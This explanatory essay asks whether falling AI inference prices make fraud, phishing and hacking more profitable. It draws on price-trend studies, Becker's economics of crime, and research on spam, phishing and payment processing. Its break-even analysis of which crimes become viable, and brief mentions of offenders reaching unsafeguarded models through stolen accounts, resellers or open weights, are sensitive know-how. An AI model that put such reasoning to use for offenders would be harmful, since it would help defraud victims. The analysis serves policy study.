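# Will falling inference costs change the economics of AI-enabled crime?

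## What does running an AI model cost, and how fast is the cost falling?

AI-enabled crime is crime in which offenders use an AI model for part of the work, such as writing a fraudulent message, keeping up a conversation with a victim, imitating a voice, or looking for a flaw in a company's software. The cost of running a model at any given level of ability has fallen several-fold a year since 2023. Whether that matters for crime depends on what has been holding offenders back. If some of them hold back because AI is too expensive, falling prices will remove that restraint and make previously unprofitable crimes profitable. If the obstacle is something else, such as finding victims who will pay or getting stolen money out of the banking system, cheaper AI will save offenders a little money and change little else. Prices come first here because they have not all moved in the same direction.

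### What one task costs

Developers train a model once and then run it many times. Running a trained model is called *inference*. Companies charge for it by the *token*, a unit of text about three-quarters of an English word long, and output tokens (what the model generates) have a higher price than input tokens (what the user sends). The inference cost of a task is the number of input tokens times their price plus the number of output tokens times theirs. People who run a model on their own machines pay for hardware and power instead.

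Most users rely on *hosted* models, which a company runs on its own computers, where it can monitor use and close accounts. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and run it outside the developer's control. *Frontier* models are the most capable at a given date.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list for late 2026 puts the frontier model GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also lists $8 and $40 for its most capable generally available model. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to the vendor Yotta Labs (2026).

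Long conversations use far more input than output because the software has to send the whole conversation to the model again before every reply. An exchange of 100 messages, 50 from each side, with 60 words (about 80 tokens) per message and 1,000 tokens of standing instructions, uses 250,000 tokens of input and 4,000 tokens of output. Providers reduce the cost with *caching*, a steep discount on input that they have recently processed and stored. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens for fresh input to GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.40 per million for cached input, plus a small premium for storing new text in the cache.

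An agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing a command to a software tool, reading the result and then issuing the next command. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and runs for 200 steps, each of which adds 300 tokens of the model's own output and 700 tokens of results. Because the model processes the whole history again at each step, the run uses 21.9 million input tokens and 60,000 output tokens.

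| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-message exchange, no caching | $0.03 | $0.54 | $2.16 |
| 100-message exchange, cached | under $0.01 | $0.09 | $0.35 |
| 200-step agent run, no caching | $2.22 | $44.40 | $177.60 |
| 200-step agent run, cached | $0.27 | $3.29 | $13.17 |

These figures are illustrative, and real bills vary a lot. Luna's cache rates here are double those on OpenAI's half-price "Flex" tier. A conversation that stretches over days loses most of the caching discount. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, and providers bill that reasoning as output. Adding 500 reasoning tokens before each of the 50 replies would add $1 to the exchange on Astra and about a cent on Luna. Speech costs more than text. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for an active voice session, or $1.50 for half an hour.

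Even so, the difference in cost between the two tasks matters. The exchange costs three cents on a cheap model, so a further tenfold fall in price would save less than three cents, which would hardly affect anyone's decision to commit fraud. The agent run on a frontier model is a significant expense, particularly for someone who needs hundreds of attempts to succeed once.

### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

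The best estimate of the trend comes from a group at MIT. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures what it costs to reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. Using old price listings from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025, it takes the cheapest provider's price for each model and multiplies it by the number of tokens the model used on the test, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. The benchmarks are GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a set of mock problems for the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

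They then fitted a regression for each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time + error

The logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a score *p*, stretches the scale near its ends, so a step from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than a step from 50 to 55. With the score held constant, β₂ gives the yearly change in price. The main result uses only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, on the reasoning that a cost-conscious buyer would choose among those.

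The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 on the mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The paper's summary figure is 5 to 10 times a year. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, is the closest of the three tests to hacking, but its estimate of 4.7 is the least certain. It rests on 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall in price.

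Users also have to compare models and prices to get the fast decline. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in the sample again, the factors by which prices fell each year dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

Which crimes might become cheaper depends partly on how much ability they require from a model. When models are sorted by GPQA-Diamond score, the price of performance fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band, where abilities were new and expensive, but by only 1.7 a year in the lowest, where they were already cheap. A routine message needs little ability, so most of the fall in its price had probably happened before the data begin.

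However, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA-Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The exact rate of increase is less reliable than the direction, since there were only seven record-setting models on GPQA-Diamond and five on each of the other tests.

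### Why other estimates differ

A much larger estimate, often cited in discussions of AI prices, comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. They fixed a level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond, listed the cheapest model to reach it at each date, and fitted a line to the logarithms of the prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, averaged over input and output. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, beat that score at $0.12 per million. Using only data from January 2024 onward, they found a median fall of 200 times a year.

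Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower numbers. They priced whole tasks while Cottier's group priced tokens, they left out the technology's first months on the market, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. I would not rely too heavily on the first reason.

Where Epoch AI could count tokens, the cost of a task had fallen almost as fast as the price of a token. At the widest gap, task costs fell by a factor of 200 a year and token prices by a factor of 400. But Epoch AI excluded reasoning models, which use the most tokens. The choice of starting point probably matters more. Each Epoch AI trend line begins with a record-setting model at its launch price, when that level of ability is most expensive, and the MIT group's factor of 31 for the highest band is not far from Epoch AI's median of 50. Developers can tune small models to the well-known tests behind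 both sets of figures, so a cheap model that matches GPT-4's score may not be as useful as GPT-4.

Mingdeng Du of Wuhan University found much slower declines in list prices in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The median price in Du's data fell from about $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold a year. The decline looks slower still within tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, while flagship prices followed no steady trend. But Du sorted models by price and market position, so these half-lives don't show how fast the price of a fixed level of ability fell. The sorting was also inconsistent. The mid tier officially spans $0.50 to $5, yet its trend line includes GPT-4 at $30. A buyer who stayed in one tier would have received a far better model each year for a somewhat lower price,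 and the half-lives don't measure that improvement.

The studies agree that better software did more than better chips to lower costs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated software's contribution by looking only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. Those prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. After adjusting for hardware getting about 30 per cent cheaper annually, they attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. One such advance is the "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of a model for each token. In Du's example, a model with 671 billion parameters uses 37 billion at a time.

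Competition also helped lower prices. Du dates a break in the price series to May 2024, when OpenAI offered GPT-4-level performance for $5 instead of $30 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14.

### Prices in the second half of 2026

Token prices kept falling in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41 per cent between March and early September. At that pace, the price would fall by a factor of nearly three in a year. Ramp's figure is an average, so unlike the MIT measure, it also falls when firms switch to cheaper models. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, cautions that no single token price captures all activity.

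List prices were more erratic. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September at double the price of its previous flagship, according to Yotta Labs, and halved the price of its smaller tiers the same month. It later priced GPT-6.2 Astra a fifth below GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also cut its prices by a fifth, from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* shows the price of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon doubling to $4 and $20 on 1 December, when a promotion ended.

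Some of the recent fall in prices may not last. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes it to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that the rent for GPUs, the chips that run the models, rose over the same year. Savings from better algorithms are permanent, but a price war lasts only while both companies are willing to lose money. Anyone who rents GPUs to run an open-weight model already pays the higher rents.

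### Three different prices

The 5- to 10-fold yearly fall applies to the price of a fixed level of ability. That price helps determine the cost of crimes for which an existing level of skill is enough, and how long an offender would have to wait for a harder crime to become affordable. If the trend holds, the $13 agent run in the table will cost between $1.30 and $2.60 a year later, with the same ability.

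The price of the best available performance has risen, at least on the benchmarks through 2025. An offender whose plan works only with a frontier model doesn't benefit from the falling price of last year's models until one of them can do the job. By then, cheap models have become more capable and that level of ability has become cheaper, and it is easy to attribute the combined effect to price alone.

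An offender can pay less or more than the list price. Someone using a stolen account pays nothing for the tokens, someone buying through a criminal reseller pays whatever that market charges, and someone running an open-weight model pays for hardware and accepts a model that trails the frontier. Paying the list price also doesn't always give access to a model's full ability. Anthropic automatically reroutes many cybersecurity requests from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, and OpenAI lists its specialised GPT-6 Cyber, at $20 and $100, under a "Trusted Access" programme. An offender shut out of these has to spend time and money getting access, and falling token prices don't reduce either. If tokens make up a tenth of the total cost of access, a tenfold fall in their price lowers that total by 9 per cent.

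## What does the economics of crime predict when a cost falls?

Whether cheaper AI makes a crime worth committing depends on what else the crime costs and what it earns. Economists usually start from the model in Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offending like any other decision about how to use one's time. People commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from the best alternative, where utility is roughly how much they value the result. In this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

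### A single offence

Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

*p*U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)U(*Y*)

where *Y* is the gain, *p* is the probability of conviction and *f* is the punishment, converted into money. U is the person's utility function, which turns amounts of money into how much that person values them. A rise in *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive. The formula has no separate symbol for the cost of tools, so the simplest course is to subtract it from *Y*.

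For someone indifferent to risk, the formula reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Suppose an offence brings a gain of $1,000 and a 2 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to $20,000. Its expected value is $600, or $590 if the offender also has to spend $10 on AI. Making AI free would change the decision only for people who could earn between $590 and $600 legally in the same time.

Isaac Ehrlich developed the comparison with legal work in *Participation in Illegitimate Activities* (1973), which studies how people divide their time between legal and illegal activities. His later paper, *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* (1996), gives the net return from an offence as the loot minus the direct costs of getting it, the legal wage forgone, and the expected punishment, *pf*. People differ in their distaste for crime, so each person has their own threshold that the net return must exceed before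 they offend.

Total crime can therefore rise when costs fall, even if active offenders ignore the change, because the higher return draws in people who were just short of their threshold. In a population where few people are close to that threshold, hardly anyone will start offending, even after a large fall in costs.

### A crime with many attempts

Fraud and hacking often involve thousands of attempts, nearly all of which fail. The formula extends naturally:

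profit = *N*(*qV* − *m*) − *F* − *pf* − *w*

Here *N* is the number of attempts, and *q* is the *conversion rate*, the share of attempts that end in money for the offender. *V* is the loot from a successful attempt. The *marginal cost*, *m*, is the cost of one more attempt. The *fixed cost*, *F*, is what the offender pays once, however many attempts follow, for things such as tools and set-up. The chance of punishment, *p*, and its size, *f*, now apply to the whole campaign, and *w* is the legal wage the offender gives up for time not already counted in *m*.

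The crime is profitable only if an average attempt brings in more than it costs (*qV* > *m*) and there are enough attempts for that margin to cover all other costs.

As an invented example, suppose an offender makes 10,000 attempts, one in 10,000 succeeds, and a success brings in $1,500. The average attempt is then worth 15 cents. The table shows the profit at four marginal costs, first without the other costs (*F* + *pf* + *w*) and then with those costs set at $2,000 in total.

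| Cost per attempt | 10,000 attempts, before other costs | 10,000 attempts, after other costs | 100,000 attempts, after other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | −$8,500 | −$10,500 | −$87,000 |
| $0.10 | $500 | −$1,500 | $3,000 |
| $0.01 | $1,400 | −$600 | $12,000 |
| $0 | $1,500 | −$500 | $13,000 |

With 10,000 attempts, profit before other costs can't exceed $1,500, so this crime isn't profitable even if the AI is free. With 100,000 attempts, it is profitable at ten cents each. The break-even number of attempts is 40,000 at ten cents, about 14,300 at one cent and about 13,300 if attempts are free, so most of the drop comes from the fall in cost from ten cents to one cent.

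The last column is too generous to the offender, though, because it holds the other costs at $2,000 while the number of victims rises from one to ten. Ten victims mean ten times as many payments to *cash out* (turn into money the offender can safely spend), more conversations to manage and more reports to the police. If handling each victim costs $1,400 in labour and fees, a success is worth $100 after those costs and the average attempt is worth one cent. At a marginal cost of one cent per attempt, the offender then earns nothing towards the $2,000 in other costs, however many attempts they make. Even with free AI, 100,000 attempts would bring in only $1,000 after handling costs, which wouldn't cover the $2,000.

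The table also doesn't distinguish between the savings from replacing human work with a model and the savings from falling inference costs. An offender whose time is worth $20 an hour and who spends three minutes on each message has a marginal cost of $1 per message. If a model is good enough to do the same job for a cent, the offender saves $9,900 over 10,000 messages. If the model's price then falls tenfold, the offender saves only another $90.

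A better model can also raise *q*, by persuading more people, or *V*, by finding richer ones. Access to a model without safeguards determines whether the offender can use AI for the job at all, and the work of getting that access counts toward *F*. A price cut lowers only *m*, and it can never save an offender more than they now spend on AI.

### Which crimes are near the break-even point?

An attempt breaks even when its conversion rate equals its marginal cost divided by the loot. With $1,500 of loot, a 100-message exchange costing three cents on GPT-6 Luna breaks even at one success in 50,000 attempts. The 200-step agent run costing $13.17 on GPT-6.2 Astra breaks even at one in 114, or about one in 1,140 if prices fall tenfold.

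Suppose the true success rate is one in 500 for both. The exchange is profitable at either price, while the agent run goes from losing about $10 per attempt to making about $1.70. A lower price therefore matters most where AI is a large part of the cost and the crime is just short of profitable. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues make a related calculation for software exploits, weighing the cost of each one against the number of machines it reaches and the money each machine yields.

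When attempts get cheaper, extra crime can come from new offenders, or from existing offenders making more attempts or moving on to less lucrative targets. An offender who starts with the most lucrative target and works down will stop when the expected gain from the next one is less than the cost of trying. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an attempt costing $1 is worthwhile only against people who would lose at least $10,000. At ten cents the minimum is $1,000, and at one cent it is $100.

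The effect could be strongest for crimes that have required individual attention. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach vastly more people, so a targeted attacker has to make up the difference by choosing victims who are worth more than average. This works only if that wealth is visible and concentrated among few people. A model that supplies the individual attention for a few cents would loosen that requirement, and offenders could start to target people of ordinary means in ways that used to be worthwhile only against the rich. The model would have to be capable enough, but its price would determine how wealthy a victim must be to be worth targeting.

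### When everyone's costs fall

The calculation so far assumes that one offender's costs fall and nothing else changes, but other offenders can buy the same models. Ehrlich points out that good targets are limited, so additional offenders have to accept less rewarding ones. Potential victims also spend more on protection as crime rises, which raises offenders' costs again.

In *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research took the argument further for phishing, in which offenders send messages that trick people into typing their passwords into a fake website. They compared phishing to fishing in open waters. Phishers draw on a limited pool of money that takes time to refill, and none of them can keep the others out. A fishery's sole owner would limit the catch to protect the stock, but independent phishers keep adding effort as long as they personally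 profit. According to the economics of open fisheries, people will therefore keep entering until the average return on an hour's work equals its cost, which is mainly what they could have earned elsewhere.

In this model, if automation lowers the cost of an hour's effort from *a* to *b*, the first people to use it still earn *a* per hour and make a profit. The profit attracts more effort, and the average return falls until it reaches *b*. By then there is more phishing, each phisher earns less per hour, and the total amount stolen is lower because the pool is more depleted.

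The last of these results depends on where the market starts. Suppose, in another invented example, that phishers together work *E* thousand hours a year and steal an average of 100 − *E* dollars per hour. With free entry, that average ends up equal to the cost of an hour.

| Cost per hour | Hours worked | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | 30,000 | $2.1 million |
| $60 | 40,000 | $2.4 million |
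| $50 | 50,000 | $2.5 million |
| $20 | 80,000 | $1.6 million |
| $10 | 90,000 | $0.9 million |

Effort rises in both cases, but the total stolen falls by 44 per cent when the cost of an hour drops from $20 to $10 and rises by 14 per cent when it drops from $70 to $60.

Herley and Florêncio argue that phishing must be past the peak. They cite a survey estimate that 66 per cent of people had already received phishing emails. They also reason that before the peak, newcomers would still find phishing profitable and keep arriving, unless there is a barrier to entry or costs exceed revenue even at the peak. The second exception describes a crime that has been too expensive to commit on a large scale. If the cost of AI is holding such a crime back, cheaper AI should increase total losses, at least at first. For a crime that is already cheap and crowded, cheaper AI could lead to more attempts and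 lower takings.

The evidence about emails is weaker than the theory. Someone who has ignored a clumsy message may still fall for a good one, so better models could increase the amount of money criminals are able to steal, while lower prices only increase the effort they put into stealing it.

New entrants can remove unusually high profits within a few years. Herley and Florêncio cite the Klondike gold rush to show how quickly people respond. More than 100,000 people set out within six months of the news reaching Seattle in July 1897, and the gold was largely gone by the summer of 1899. English privateers who raided French and Spanish ships in the 1620s kept unusually high profits for a time, because the work was dangerous and outsiders underestimated the treasure, but those profits disappeared within four years. Anything that keeps competitors out preserves the profits for longer. An offender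 with exclusive access to a powerful model without safeguards could keep earning well from it, whereas competition would soon remove the extra profit from a price cut available to everyone.

Their estimate of phishers' earnings is rough, and they warn that it could be off by a factor of two or more. They multiply 165 million US internet users by the 0.37 per cent who typed a password into a phishing site each year, assume that half of those people lost money, and apply a median loss of $200. This gives $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted estimate. Divided among the 113,000 participants that another study had counted in an underground market, the $61 million comes to about $540 each.

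Using the same survey's mean loss of $886 instead of the median would raise the total to about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio distrust the mean because a few exaggerated claims can inflate it, but if a few victims do lose large sums, the median leaves out most of the money. Free entry also implies little about how earnings are distributed, so a small number of skilled groups could earn a lot even if the average is a few hundred dollars.

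Phishing can be harmful even when it earns little. Herley and Florêncio consider the loss of trust in email and online commerce more significant than the stolen money, and that damage can grow with the number of attempts even as phishers' revenue falls.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley later asked, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2013), why most people escape harm online despite weak passwords and out-of-date software. They argue that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, as security experts often say, when a determined attacker is pursuing one victim. But an attacker who targets a whole population has to cover the cost of every failed attempt, and usually can't tell in advance which attempts will fail.

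Their best example is the person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1 per cent of people do this, and that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. An attacker then gets into one account per million people tried. If the account holds $100, the average attempt is worth a hundredth of a cent. And if 100 attackers have the same idea, they all break into the same accounts, so each can expect only a hundredth of that.

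At GPT-6 Luna's price, a hundredth of a cent buys 1,000 tokens of input, so a lone attacker might come close to covering the AI bill. At 2023 prices, the attacker would have fallen far short. If 100 attackers divide the loot, each can afford only ten tokens. A more capable search would change the result much faster than another price cut. If the search found the dog's name for 10 per cent of people and the username for 10 per cent, instead of 1 per cent for each, the number of accounts opened would rise a hundredfold.

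Banks reduce the return further by stopping suspicious payments. Florêncio and Herley multiply the attacker's expected revenue by the chance that the bank fails to intervene. In the earlier example with 10,000 attempts, a new check that stops half of the payments cuts the value of an attempt from 15 cents to 7.5 cents. If each attempt costs ten cents, the offender goes from a $500 profit to a $250 loss, before any other costs.

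An attack can also be profitable and still not happen, because attackers choose whichever method pays best. Florêncio and Herley give the example of hijacking a banking session while the customer is logged in, which is harder than using a stolen password and often yields less. When cheaper AI lowers the cost of many methods at once, some will become profitable but attackers will have no reason to use them.

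The argument applies only to attackers who want money and don't care whom they take it from. It doesn't cover spies, stalkers or people seeking revenge, to whom a particular victim may be worth far more than the money in an account. It also holds only if attackers can't identify the vulnerable people beforehand. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, says that financially motivated attackers need either costs that scale well or an efficient way of finding viable targets. Cheap inference helps with costs. Finding viable targets depends on what models are able to do, and if they are good enough at it, the dog's-name example is much less reassuring.

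### How strongly do offenders respond?

The theory is useful only if offenders respond to incentives. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviewed economic research on police, punishment and work, mostly from the previous twenty years. It found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. In the formula, *w* therefore seems to matter, as does *p* to the extent that police affect it, but the evidence that *f* matters is weak.

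In separate work on medium and large US cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimated that 10 per cent more police reduces crime by about 5 per cent, when each crime is weighted by its cost. The effect was larger for violent crime than for property crime. Some of it may come from locking offenders up, which prevents crime even if no one is deterred. The estimate is also specific to city police, so it can't be applied to a fraudster working from another country, who may have little to fear from the victim's local police.

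Becker noted that judges commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk. If they do, the marginal offender will accept a lower average income from crime than from legal work for the chance of a large win. This fits badly with a precise break-even point, because some people will continue below it.

None of this research measures what happens when the tools of crime get cheaper. The evidence on jobs is probably the closest substitute, because saving a dollar on tools makes crime more attractive relative to legal work by as much as losing a dollar in legal wages. If people respond to a change in wages, they should respond to a similar saving on tools. Saving nine cents on each of 10,000 attempts adds up to $900, which is large enough to compare with wages, but a total saving of $90 on the same campaign probably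 isn't.

A common objection is that offenders don't do sums like these, since many act on impulse or have little idea of the risks. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reports that the perceived risk of punishment often differs greatly from the actual risk, and that people's behaviour mostly follows the perceived risk. Becker replies that the theory doesn't assume "perfect knowledge" or "lightning-fast calculation", only a tendency for people to do more of what pays better.

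A second reply applies to repeated online crime and doesn't require individual offenders to calculate. In Florêncio and Herley's account, attackers repeat attacks that make money, others copy them, and people abandon attacks that lose money. Trial and error can therefore lead a criminal market towards profitable methods even when the people in it understand little about why those methods work.

The replies don't apply to mistakes that everyone shares. Stories about easy money can keep attracting newcomers to a crime that pays badly, as Herley and Florêncio think happened with phishing. They suggest that experienced phishers may earn more by selling tools and services to beginners than by phishing. Reports about what criminals can do with AI could also attract people who overestimate their prospects, even if token prices haven't changed. The number of new offenders or tools for sale is therefore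 poor evidence that cheaper AI has made crime profitable.

### What should be observable

If falling inference costs are changing the economics of crime, several things should follow:

- Crimes with large AI bills, such as hacking with long agent runs, should grow more after a price cut than routine phishing, where the bill was already tiny.
- Growth should continue when an existing level of ability gets cheaper, even if no better model appears. A jump after the release of a more capable model at the same price would point to ability, and a jump after safeguards fail would point to access.
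- Attempts should rise faster than total losses, with more attacks on people and firms that were previously not worth the trouble.
- Early users of a cheaper method should earn unusually high profits, which then shrink as others copy them.
- Offenders should care about AI prices: they should look for cheaper models, ration their use of expensive ones and cut back when prices rise.
- If cash-out is the real bottleneck, cheaper AI should push up the fees of the people who move stolen money, with little increase in the amount stolen.

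## What limited crime when earlier costs fell close to zero?

Email and internet telephony have made contacting strangers almost free, so their history shows what else limits crime. Email spam is the better documented case because researchers observed the business from the inside. Much of the evidence concerns sellers of unlicensed medicines and pirated software rather than outright thieves, but these sellers also had to find people who would pay and a way to collect the money.

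### What a spam email earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives a rough cost of at least $250 per thousand letters for advertising by post. At the time, criminal services charged just under $80 to send a million emails, so an email was over 3,000 times cheaper than a letter. Kanich and colleagues tried to measure what spammers got for the money.

The researchers infiltrated Storm, a *botnet*, or network of infected computers controlled by a criminal operator. Storm's operators passed instructions through relay machines to the infected computers that sent the emails. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the instructions so that links in the emails led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The copy of the pharmacy site let visitors fill a basket but showed an error at checkout, and the researchers counted each checkout attempt as a sale. They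 added no spam to what Storm was already sending.

| Pharmacy campaign, 26 days | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 baskets totalled $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. Pharmacies usually paid 40 to 50 per cent of a sale to whoever brought in the customer, which left the spammer with about $4 per million. Someone who hired a criminal service to send these emails would have paid more than $25,000 and earned about $1,400. For that person to break even, the price would have had to fall another twentyfold, although each email already cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

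Storm kept sending the emails anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid only for the botnet's upkeep, which the researchers put at roughly the cost of "two or three good programmers". The relays handled about 1.5 per cent of the network, so the whole network may have brought in about $7,000 a day. These figures rest on 28 purchases in one campaign, and the researchers warn against applying the conversion rate to other spam. Chance could easily have moved the count by a third, but that is far too little to close a twentyfold gap.

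Filters stopped most of the emails. Mail servers rejected three-quarters of them, and many of the rest went to junk folders. Of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' test accounts, about one in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. Spammers could send more to compensate, but computers that sent a lot of spam soon ended up on blacklists, and many mail servers then refused their messages.

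Willing customers were scarce too. Only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy anything. Two other Storm campaigns asked people to run a program that supposedly displayed a greeting card, and about one email in 265,000 and one in 178,000 succeeded, respectively. Those emails were about 50 to 70 times as effective as the pharmacy ones, probably because running a program cost the recipient nothing up front. Cheap contact helps offenders more when they need only a click than when they need a payment.

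The spam industry as a whole earned little compared with the harm it caused. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. According to a passage quoted by Hern (2012) in *The economics of spam*, that cost includes time wasted on junk, important messages lost in junk folders, filtering services, and servers with more than five times the capacity that email would otherwise need.

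The two totals aren't strictly comparable, since one covers the world and the other only the United States. Reiley and Rao estimated in an earlier version of *The Economics of Spam* that society lost $100 for every dollar of spammers' profit, three times the ratio for car theft. If cheap AI mainly multiplies failed attempts, the harm could likewise fall mostly on people who never lose money to a criminal.

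Almost anyone could afford to send some email, but a few operators sent much of the spam. Removing one big spammer in 2009 cut the world's email traffic by a third, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). KrebsOnSecurity's *PharmaLeaks* (2012) noted that spam's share of email fell to historic lows a few years later, then began to creep back up as rival pharmacy programs competed for the customers of those that had collapsed. The price of sending an email doesn't explain these swings, which followed the rise and fall of particular operations.

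### What happened to telephone calls

Internet calling made automated calls, or *robocalls*, extremely cheap, much as email had done for written messages. It also let a caller in any country display a false number on the recipient's screen. Americans came to receive billions of robocalls a month, some of them legitimate reminders and notices. Many people stopped answering numbers they didn't recognise, so numbers they trusted became more valuable.

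US regulators responded with call authentication, which large phone companies had to adopt by the end of June 2021. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that shows how confident it is that the caller has the right to use the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature. This makes it harder to display someone else's number, but a fraudster can still rent a real one, and calls that pass through older equipment can lose their signatures.

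Robocallers still made billions of calls a month after the deadline. Complaints about unwanted calls to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but reported losses from phone fraud rose. Authentication may have contributed to the fall in complaints, but so may call blocking and legal action against phone companies that carried illegal calls. The rise in losses suggests that the number of calls is a poor guide to the amount of money stolen. A recording can reach millions of people, but someone then has to talk the few who respond into paying. Until recently, that took human labour, some of it forced labour in scam compounds.

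### Getting paid

Most spammers worked on commission for *affiliate programs*, which ran the online shops, supplied the goods and collected the payments. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and Jordan, 2012) analysed the internal records of three of these programs, which covered four years and more than $170 million in sales.

The programs depended on ordinary payment cards. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that card networks such as Visa supplied over 95 per cent of revenue at one large online pharmacy. To take cards, a shop needs a *merchant account* with a bank that receives the payments on its behalf. The bank has to cover refunds if the shop disappears, so it charges risky merchants more. An ordinary shop might pay under 2 per cent of its takings in fees, while a high-risk one could pay 10 per cent or more. The bank would commonly hold back another 10 per cent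 of the high-risk shop's revenue for three to six months.

Few banks wanted such customers even on those terms. In 2011, members of the same team found that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95 per cent of the spam they studied. A seller who lost a web address could replace it in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks.

*Priceless* examines what happened when banks closed these accounts. Over two years, the researchers completed 429 purchases from 40 affiliate programs and recorded which account received each payment. Meanwhile, drug and software companies made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which could fine the banks involved. When an account went out of use, the researchers checked what happened to their next purchase from the same program.

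| Next purchase from the program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly drove programs to other banks. Moving was expensive, because a program that left a bank was likely to forfeit the revenue that bank had held back, in many cases more than $1 million. Outright failure was more common after complaints only among sellers of pirated software. No later purchase succeeded for 6 of their 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. For pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so there is no sign that complaints put them out of business.

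The numbers are small, and companies chose which sellers to complain about, so this isn't a clean experiment. The sellers' own messages make the software result more convincing. One program told its advertisers in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A forum member soon reported that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software). McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of a major software manufacturer, which went after every program and every new account the programs opened. Complaints against pharmacies were less comprehensive. Cheaper spam would not have helped a software seller that had no bank.

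The sellers that survived tried to keep investigators out, sometimes losing many sales as a result. After one pharmacy program began demanding photo identification from new customers, an advertiser complained that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through. McCoy reports in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that payment processors later built systems to block test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

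Offenders who run fake online shops with AI face the same problem. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* warns that AI tools can produce content for these shops at scale. It also describes the trouble scammers take to hide the links between their websites and the merchant accounts that collect the money.

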